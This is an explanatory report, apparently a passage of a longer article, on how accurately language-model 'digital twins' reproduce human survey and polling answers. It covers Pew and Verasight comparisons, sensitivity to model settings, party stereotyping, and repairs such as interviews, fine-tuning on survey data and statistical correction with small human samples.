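| Legal in all cases | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| Legal in most cases | 37% | 49% | 32% |
| Illegal in most cases | 28% | 37% | 49% |
| Illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Average error | | 10.5 points | 10.0 points |

GPT-5.1 scored slightly better, although it produced a narrow majority against legal abortion. Claude got the overall balance right but missed the people with the strongest views on each side.

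Pew found that simulated answers generally fell at the ends of a scale with GPT-5.1 and in the middle with Claude. About 68 percent of Americans were concerned about the price of gasoline, split evenly between "very" and "somewhat" concerned. Nearly all the simulated respondents from both models were concerned, but GPT-5.1's were mostly "very" concerned and Claude's mostly "somewhat". A researcher's estimate of the strength of opinion would therefore depend largely on the choice of model.

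The models also did well on different questions. Pew Research Center's *Different models get different questions correct* lists 23 questions on which at least one model came within 5 points. Both did so on only one, whether people have a retirement account, and each seems to have done so alone on 11 others. GPT-5.1 did well on Trump's approval, the cost of housing and the type of neighbourhood people prefer, while Claude did well on satisfaction with the country, Trump's tariffs and the suspension of asylum applications.

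So little overlap is about what chance would produce. If the survey had around 100 questions and each model matched 12 of them at random, they would share

12 × 12 / 100 = 1.4

questions on average. If some questions were easy for any model, the overlap should have been larger.

This makes it risky to draw conclusions about topics from one model's results. About half of Claude's 11 questions concern Trump or his policies, so its results alone would suggest that models do best on partisan subjects. GPT-5.1's list is more mixed. But both lists are short, and Pew found no subject or type of question that was a particular strength of either model.

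### Hundreds of defensible settings

Researchers must choose a model, a prompt format, the facts in each persona and several technical settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of 0, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Researchers often have no strong reason to prefer one combination of choices, so they can try several and report the one whose results they like best.

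Cummins measured how much difference these choices make, using 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. One scale measured belief that people generally get what they deserve. The other compared people's gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated all 85 people with nine models, at either two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures. This gave 28 combinations. The personas contained no traits, only age and gender, or a full set of traits, and the models received the questions all together, one scale at a time, or one by one. In total there were

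28 × 3 × 3 = 252 combinations

Among the people, the correlation between the two scales was 0.26. Among the 232 simulated samples for which Cummins could calculate it, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so a researcher could have reported a strong link in either direction, or none. The results for GPT-3.5 with full personas and one question at a time show how much a single setting can matter:

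| Temperature | Simulated correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | −0.18 |

The human correlation comes from only 85 people, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26. The simulated samples therefore did not look much worse than a very small human sample.

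Small samples cannot explain all of the variation in the correlations. By chance, correlations from samples of 85 people should have a standard deviation of about 0.1, but the standard deviation across 31 simulated samples generated at temperature 0 was 0.37.

The setting that most often beat the human halves used no information about the people, so a model can evidently produce a realistic correlation without simulating particular individuals. Settings that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at reproducing the correlation between the scales.

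Cummins then repeated the interview test by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 predicted one answer from a person's other answers, using 500 of the ANES participants and 66 combinations of settings. For each combination, Cummins compared how strongly each pair of questions was related in the human and simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of strengths was 0.72 in the original study. In the 53 combinations that produced usable results, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

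The 0.84 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it came from a combination that gave complete answers for fewer than 100 people. Its average error in the strength of the relationships was also larger, at 0.09 compared with 0.05 in the original study. A correlation can be high even when every relationship is too strong or too weak by a similar factor.

Some settings in these experiments should affect the results. Removing party and ideology from a persona, for example, takes away useful information. In the study of the 85 people, the amount of information had a clear average effect on four of five measures of accuracy, while the way the questions were presented had a clear effect on only one. The full ranges therefore overstate the effect of arbitrary choices, though the temperature results show that such choices can matter a great deal.

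Trying many settings makes a false success likely. If each of k independent settings has a 5 percent chance of matching the human data by accident, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^k

which is 64 percent for 20 settings. Real settings are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the problem is the same.

Cummins recommends choosing the settings on one part of the human data and checking them on the rest. In the study of 85 people, the best setting for one half gave a correlation of 0.169, almost identical to the human correlation of 0.165. In the other half, the same setting gave −0.02, compared with 0.36 for humans. With the larger ANES sample, the chosen setting performed much more consistently, at 0.88 in one half and 0.80 in the other.

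The polling company Verasight tried five OpenAI models for its 2025 test and used GPT-4o-mini because it performed best. This favoured the simulation, yet the error on zoning was still large. Verasight later used GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning and more information about each voter, but found no reliable improvement, and some results became worse.

Pew Research Center tested its settings only on the January survey. Claude's average error was 11.4 points on that survey and 12 points across all three, so it was probably only slightly higher on the other two, which is reassuring about Pew's estimate of the error. But a researcher needs human answers to make this check, and collecting them removes much of the saving expected from using simulated respondents.

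### Whether party keeps answers stable

There is a good reason to expect vote choice to be more stable than opinion on housing. Suppose a change of wording adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of support, which are

log(p / (1 − p))

for a group in which a share p supports the policy. Adding 0.5 raises support from 50 to 62 percent, but only from 95 to 97 percent. When party already settles the answer, a small push has little room to act.

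In the earlier invented example, 95 percent of Democrats and 6 percent of Republicans vote for the Democrat, while 58 and 46 percent support the housing proposal. The same push would have these effects on the totals:

| Invented example | Vote for the Democrat | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Change if the model draws answers from the correct shares | +3.7 points | +12.0 points |
| Change if the model gives each group's likeliest answer | +5 points | +45 points |

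The 45-point jump happens because Republican support for the housing proposal rises from 46 to 58 percent, which turns every simulated Republican from an opponent into a supporter.

None of the experiments described here made the same change to a vote question and one that cuts across party lines, then reported how much the answers to each shifted. Cummins included the 2016 vote among the ANES questions but scored all of them together. The reordering test by Shor and colleagues had no vote question.

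Their policy questions provide some indirect evidence. Support varied least on border patrols and legal status for immigrants, which divide the parties sharply. It varied most on the two questions about abortion exceptions. Average support for both was low, which suggests that the questions presented these exceptions as the only grounds for abortion. If so, people on either side of the abortion debate could reject them, and party would predict answers poorly. Background checks do not fit the pattern, because almost every persona supported them and total support still varied by nearly 12 points.

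In Pew's comparison, two models' estimates of how many Trump voters approved of him were within 2 points of each other, but their estimates of how many approved very strongly differed by 42 points. Party seems to have determined whether the simulated voters approved, but not how strongly they did.

A model can be wrong about which party likes a politician even when views of him are closely tied to party, as views of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., Trump's health secretary, were in 2026. According to Pew Research Center, 74 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of him. Claude put the figure at 85 percent, but 63 percent of the Republicans simulated by GPT-5.1 had an unfavourable view. GPT-5.1 may have relied on older text about Kennedy, who had sought the presidency as a Democrat and then as an independent before he endorsed Trump in August 2024.

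## Does more information about the respondent repair the answers?

### Taking party out of the persona

Every attempted repair changes one suspected cause of the errors, so its results are evidence for or against that cause. The simplest repair is to delete party and ideology from the respondent's description. If models rely on party stereotypes, deleting these details should make political answers less accurate for individuals and shrink the false gap between parties on subjects like housing.

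The first prediction holds. GPT-3.5 could hardly distinguish warm ratings from cold ones when Bisbee and colleagues gave it personas without political traits, and GPT-4.1-mini's answers also moved away from the human ones when party was removed from its personas. Bisbee and colleagues also found that the other traits had contributed little. They ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, and the two sets of ratings were correlated overall, but the correlation within each party was essentially zero. Any difference the model had shown in April between a young Democrat and an old one was gone after OpenAI's update, and party was the main part of the pattern that remained.

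The same problem does not necessarily make vote totals less accurate. Li and colleagues' census-based personas did not include a party, yet they came closer to the 2024 results than personas with invented politics. A model can predict that Wyoming will vote Republican without being able to tell which of its residents are Republicans.

These studies don't settle the second prediction, because none reports the party gap on a cross-cutting item with party left out of the persona. The prediction would be easy to test because each twin's human counterpart has a known party. A researcher could delete party from the prompt, ask about zoning again and calculate the gap as before.

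Bisbee and colleagues also tried to weaken the stereotype while keeping party in the persona. People tend to think the other side is more extreme than it is, and a reviewer suggested that "You are a Republican" might draw out this outsider's view. With first-person personas, simulated partisans were less hostile to the other side, but the average error in their ratings grew for every group except liberals and Muslims.

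### Voting records and a related attitude

Morris and colleagues added information instead. They started from the best model in Verasight's first test and compared it with three new versions:

- the same model, told to reason step by step and given each person's official turnout record for the 2024 primaries and general election
- GPT-5 with the same additions
- GPT-5 with those additions and the person's real opinion of Trump's tariffs.

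The questions covered Trump's approval, the vote for Congress, and whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or offer them legal status. Of the four versions tested, a different one did best on each question. The version with the most information came within 1 point of the human poll on the vote for Congress, but it was the least accurate on Trump's approval and missed by 11.3 points on immigration.

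Adding attitudes improved the match between individuals and their twins, but not the totals. Morris and colleagues suspect this was because the model assigned undecided people to the wrong answers. The pattern is roughly what we would expect if missing information limits individual accuracy and something else distorts the totals.

The design is a weak test of whether more information helps, though, because an opinion of Trump's tariffs adds little information beyond party and ideology. A better test would add a fact about the respondent, such as home ownership, and repeat the zoning question.

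### Two-hour interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) adds much more information about each respondent. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart.

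*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that in the first version of the study, interview-based twins matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people reproduced their own, compared with about 70 percent for demographic personas. The current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, and leaves out 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. Several of the researchers have founded or own shares in companies that sell simulations of people.

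| 150 General Social Survey questions | Individual accuracy | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic persona, including party and ideology | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

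The last column makes the demographic persona look respectable, but it was only 1.1 points better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added 9 points. Most of that gain came from questions that have little to do with opinion:

| Individual accuracy by type of question | Demographic persona | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
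| Political attitudes and vote | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Descriptions of oneself, such as health or class | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
| Facts and behaviour | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

Interviews improved accuracy by 15 to 21 points on facts and self-descriptions but by only 4 or 5 points on attitudes. Park and colleagues had a model check 200 of the transcripts. The answer was stated outright for 32 percent of the factual items and 16 percent of the self-descriptions, but for only 1 or 2 percent of the attitudes. If a respondent says she has been on disability for 17 years, for example, that implies she has no supervisor at work, but it probably doesn't reveal what she thinks of the courts.

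Earlier survey answers improved predictions of attitudes more than interviews did. They also made the task easier, because the researchers removed only the question they were predicting. When a twin predicted a person's view of sex before marriage, its input still included that person's view of premarital sex between teenagers aged 14 to 16.

The added material did not help in five games played for real money. The interviews gave a basis for guessing a person's choices in only 5.5 percent of cases, so the missing-information explanation predicts this failure as well as the successes.

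The clearest support for that explanation comes from models trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. After such training, an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached only 62.2 percent accuracy with demographic personas. With interviews and survey answers, it reached 75.2 percent, up from 69.0 percent without the training. Five demographic traits carry too little information for even a trained model to predict individual answers accurately. When the persona is more detailed, a model that is only prompted leaves some of the information unused, as in Taiwan.

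### What the interviews did to stereotypes

Richer personas also made the simulated public look more like the real one. The average strength of the correlation between two answers fell from 0.36 with demographic personas to 0.21 with personas that combined interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.12 among participants. The correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among participants.

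Some of the excess arises because any predictor leaves out the random part of people's answers. Park and colleagues measured this effect with a statistical model built from decision trees and trained on survey answers, with no political articles in its training data. Its correlations were 1.45 times as strong as the human ones. For language models, the ratios were 2.83 with demographic personas and 1.74 with the combined personas. Dividing these by 1.45 leaves ratios of about 2.0 and 1.2, so the missing randomness does not explain all of the excess.

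The model does seem to fill in missing details about a respondent with their party's positions, and it does this less when fewer details are missing. Stereotyping and missing information are therefore hard to separate, since a model may stereotype because it lacks information.

### Good estimates and poor single answers

The same study contains strong evidence for a different explanation. For 200 participants, the researchers also had the model state a probability for every answer option. They scored these with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what the person answered, and compared the result with a reference forecast:

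skill = 1 − (model's Brier score) / (reference Brier score)

The reference forecast gave every respondent the sample's true answer shares. To match it, a model has to estimate those shares well. If 30 percent of people support a policy and a model gives everyone a 60 percent chance of supporting it, the model's expected score is 0.21 + 0.30² = 0.30. The reference scores 0.21, so the model's skill is −0.43.

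With demographic personas alone, Claude's skill was +0.03, so it must have estimated the national shares well on most questions. But when it had to pick one answer for each person from the same facts, its average answers were off by 0.31 standard deviations and its answers were only 0.70 times as spread out as the human ones.

On these questions, much of the error arose when the model turned its estimate into an answer, as the likeliest-answer explanation predicts. The result may not carry over to new issues. Researchers have published General Social Survey results for half a century, so a model could easily have learned them, and asking for probabilities did not prevent Verasight's large errors on taxes and Venezuela.

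### Years of earlier answers

A Dutch study, *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), found less favourable results for personas built from survey histories. It used a panel that has surveyed the same households for years, building personas from answers given before 2023 and predicting later answers for samples of 500 people. Because the models were recent, the 2023 cutoff limited the information in the personas but not the models' training data.

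These are the results for GPT-5.4 on the panel's regular questionnaires, which cover subjects such as health, work, politics and religion:

| Persona | Individual accuracy | Distance from human answer shares (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus the past answers closest in meaning to the question | 53.1% | 0.306 |

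The distributions improved a good deal, but from a low starting point. For the baseline without personas, the researchers sent the model the same prompt 500 times, so there was little to make its answers differ. Background facts alone produced about 70 percent of the improvement.

In the Dutch study, past answers raised individual accuracy by 2.4 points over background facts, compared with about 9 points over demographics in the American study. The American gain was probably larger because the known answers more closely resembled the missing ones. They came from the same questionnaire on the same occasion, while the Dutch personas drew on one-off surveys about other topics, sometimes years old.

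Jia and colleagues also sorted people into groups with similar answers and checked whether their twins fell into the same groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, nearly every combination of model and persona scored close to 0, and the best scored 0.13. A market researcher using the twins to identify types of voter or customer would have found types that do not exist among the real people.

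The simulated answers were closest to the human distributions on family, politics and values, and religion, and furthest from them on social integration, leisure and personality. Individual accuracy was highest on questions where most people gave the same answer. The researchers conclude that the main limit is how much human answers vary, not the model or the persona. But any method that guesses the most common answer does better on such questions, so this pattern does not show how much the personas contributed.

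### Stable differences within a party

Drawing each answer at random from a model's probabilities can correct the totals, but it creates another problem. A simulated Republican who supports a housing proposal with probability 0.46 may support it today and oppose it tomorrow. Bang and colleagues measure this with test-retest reliability, the correlation between two answers from the same person to the same question:

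reliability = variance between persons / (variance between persons + random variance within persons)

Noise can hide a stereotype without removing it. If two questions have the same reliability and the noise is independent, the correlation between the answers is

observed correlation = correlation between stable views × reliability

Suppose that real people's stable views on two issues have a correlation of 0.25 and their answers have a reliability of 0.8, so the observed correlation is 0.20. Simulated partisans who follow the party line might have a stable correlation of 0.50, which gives an observed correlation of 0.40 at the same reliability. Adding noise until their reliability falls to 0.4 would lower the observed correlation to 0.20, matching real people, but the simulated partisans would then change their answers far too often between repeated surveys.

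Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting differences from its own party. Their method has four steps:

1. A random draw gives each persona a level of political engagement, priorities among six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each issue relative to people with similar politics. A persona might be "noticeably more liberal" than them on climate. Highly engaged personas get no such deviations. Those with middling engagement get one on about half of the issues, and those with low engagement on about 80 percent, in keeping with Converse's finding that the least attentive are the least consistent.
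2. The model assigns a probability to each answer option.
3. The researchers sharpen these probabilities as they did for ordinary personas, but with a power of about 6.7 instead of 20, so a 58 to 42 split becomes only about 90 to 10.
4. They adjust the answers to match human totals within each party. If 60 percent of simulated Republicans support a proposal but a survey found 46 percent, every Republican persona's probability of support is multiplied by 46/60. The personas keep their order from least to most supportive.

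The main test used 14 questions that a group of Americans had answered twice, ten days apart. Qwen3.8-27B simulated the respondents, and every simulated sample received the party adjustment. The correlation error below is the overall distance between the simulated and human tables of correlations.

| | Correlation error | Reliability (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 |
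| Demographic personas with more random answers | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Personas with invented life stories | 1.46 | 0.43 |
| Demographic personas, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Personas with lasting deviations | 1.68 | 0.95 |

The noisy personas have the lowest errors only because they give contradictory answers. Real people switched to the other side of the scale in 8.1 percent of cases, while personas with lasting deviations did so in 7.4 percent and the main alternatives in 15 to 18 percent. When Bang and colleagues compared all the methods at 90 percent of human reliability, their method had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys.

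Prompt length does not explain the gain, because adding invented hobbies and routines left the error at 2.10. Removing the issues on which the persona disagrees with their party raised the error from 1.68 to 1.85. So a model can represent a Republican who disagrees with other Republicans when the persona includes those disagreements. These results favour missing information as the explanation over an inability to depart from a stereotype, although models evidently stay close to one when given only a demographic persona.

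The repair does not make individual answers more accurate, because the deviations are random and will usually be wrong for the real person behind the persona. It also cannot show whether a model would get party gaps right, because its last step takes those gaps from human data. This is a serious problem for a pollster with a new question, who would need to know how many Republicans support the proposal before simulating them.

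Bang and colleagues list further limits. They tested only American political surveys, in which party is the main division, and researchers must name each issue in advance. Simulated respondents' reactions to news-style messages remained several times too strong. With GPT-6.1-Sol, whose probabilities were unavailable, the method reduced the correlation error when the researchers matched only national totals (2.47, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative). When they matched party totals, another method had a lower error (1.91, compared with 2.22).

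### Training on survey answers

Another approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. In 2025, Suh and colleagues released SubPOP, a collection of 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 groups of Americans. The training penalises the gap between the human shares p and the model's probabilities q, summed over the answer options:

penalty = Σ p log(p / q)

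If 58 percent of a group supports a policy, the penalty is 0 when the model assigns a probability of 0.58 to support and about 1.26 when it assigns 0.99. The method therefore directly penalizes giving one answer for everyone. It also supplies text about public opinion that the model may have lacked.

How far this carries over to questions outside the training data is disputed. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, chose SubPOP because Suh and colleagues had shown that it worked on unseen surveys and groups. In their own tests it made little difference. They used three small open models and GPT-4o mini, and measured the error in the average answer as a percentage of the human average:

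| Error without human correction | Calories eaten in a day | Living standard compared with parents | Supreme Court justices' neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 88% | 48% | 31% |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 181% | 45% | 33% |
| Model trained on earlier waves of the same survey | 7% | 34% | 63% |

The calorie question is an unfair test of SubPOP because it asked people to list what they had eaten, while SubPOP contains multiple-choice questions. The other two questions come from the same Pew panel as the training data, and on those SubPOP changed the error by only 2 or 3 points. The 31 percent error on the Supreme Court question is about 1.1 steps on a four-step scale.

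Training (last row) almost removed the error on calories, where the earlier wave had asked the identical question. But simply reusing people's previous answers gave an error of 8 percent. Training doubled the error on the Supreme Court question, which earlier waves had not asked.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a more successful model, small enough to run on a laptop, that was trained on survey results without individual records. Error was measured as the share of answers that would have to change for the simulated and human distributions to match. On held-out questions from types of survey it had trained on, the model's error was 4.5 percent, while giving every group the national figure produced an error of 5.6 percent. On new questions, the model's error was 4.7 percent. Two much larger Claude models, given only a few examples in the prompt,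 did better on the new questions, with errors of 3.3 and 3.7 percent.

Survey results help most on questions close to those in the training data and least when a pollster asks an unfamiliar question, so poor training text seems to be part of the problem.

### Subtracting the model's error

The last repair leaves the simulated answers as they are and corrects the total. Krsteski and colleagues put the real question to a small group of people, compare their answers with those of their twins, and use the difference to adjust a much larger simulated sample:

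estimate = λ × (average of N simulated answers) + average of (yⱼ − λŷⱼ) over n people

Here yⱼ is person j's real answer, ŷⱼ is the twin's answer, and λ is the weight given to the model, from 0 (ignore it) to 1 (use it fully).

Take a case like the zoning question. Of 10,000 simulated respondents, 59 percent support a proposal. The pollster also asks 100 people, of whom 28 support it, while 60 of their twins do. With λ = 1, the estimate is

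0.59 + (0.28 − 0.60) = 0.27

The model was 32 points too high for the people the pollster could check, so the formula subtracts 32 points from the simulated total. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 0.295 + (0.28 − 0.30) = 0.275. Using only the 100 people's answers gives 0.28.

If the human answers alone give 28 percent, the simulation needs to justify its place by making the estimate more precise. When N is very large and λ has its best value, the formula reduces the variance by a share equal to r², where r is the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. The gain in effective sample size is then

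r² / (1 − r²)

The correction helps most on questions where party already predicts the answer well. When simulated and human answers correlate at 0.2, the average in the digital-twin study of 164 outcomes, the correction makes 100 human answers as precise as about 104. At 0.4, the correlation for the better models tested by Shor and colleagues, they are as precise as 119. For a vote where twins match 89 percent of people and the parties are about equal, the correlation is roughly 0.78, and 100 human answers are as precise as about 255.

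The results fit this calculation. Averaged over the three questions, and with 100 human answers each:

| Method | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic persona | 55.6% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Persona based on past answers | 50.8% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| Model trained on SubPOP | 86.2% | 3.5% | Under 2% |
| Model trained on earlier waves | 34.7% | 2.8% | Under 2% |

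The error fell sharply, but mostly because of the 100 people's answers. The best weight on the model, λ, averaged 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court question, so the corrected estimates relied little on the model. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the human answers alone.

The correction works equally well whether the model's errors come from stereotypes, old training text or a tendency to choose the likeliest answer, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also fixes only one number and leaves the individual answers unchanged. When applied to the whole sample for the calorie question, it reduced the error in six of seven groups but raised it for women, from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

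Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers between training and correction, and got the lowest error with 200 for training and 800 for correction. Using most of the answers for training, which they describe as common practice, gave worse estimates.

### What each repair costs

The repairs differ in how much human data they need, and in whether some of it must answer the new question itself.

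| Repair | Collected in advance | Needed for each new question |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout records and a related attitude | Official records and one survey answer per person | Nothing |
| Interviews | Two hours with each person | Nothing |
| Survey histories | Years of answers from the same people | Nothing |
| Lasting deviations from party | One survey for choosing the settings | Human totals, preferably by party |
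| Training on other surveys | Group results for thousands of questions | Nothing |
| Correction | Background facts about a large sample | About 100 human answers |

The two methods that correct the simulated totals on any question both use human answers to that question. Without those answers, a pollster has to assume that the model's error on a new issue will resemble its error on older ones, and Verasight's tests on approval, voting and immigration give little reason to expect that.

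Interviews can still save money for a team that plans to survey the same people many times. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys, and $30 for a second round of 258 answers, about 12 cents each. A simulated answer based on the interview cost 0.3 cents. Leaving aside recruitment fees and bonuses, the team would recover the $60 after simulating about two more surveys of that length, if it can accept that simulated answers to political questions will be wrong about a third of the time.
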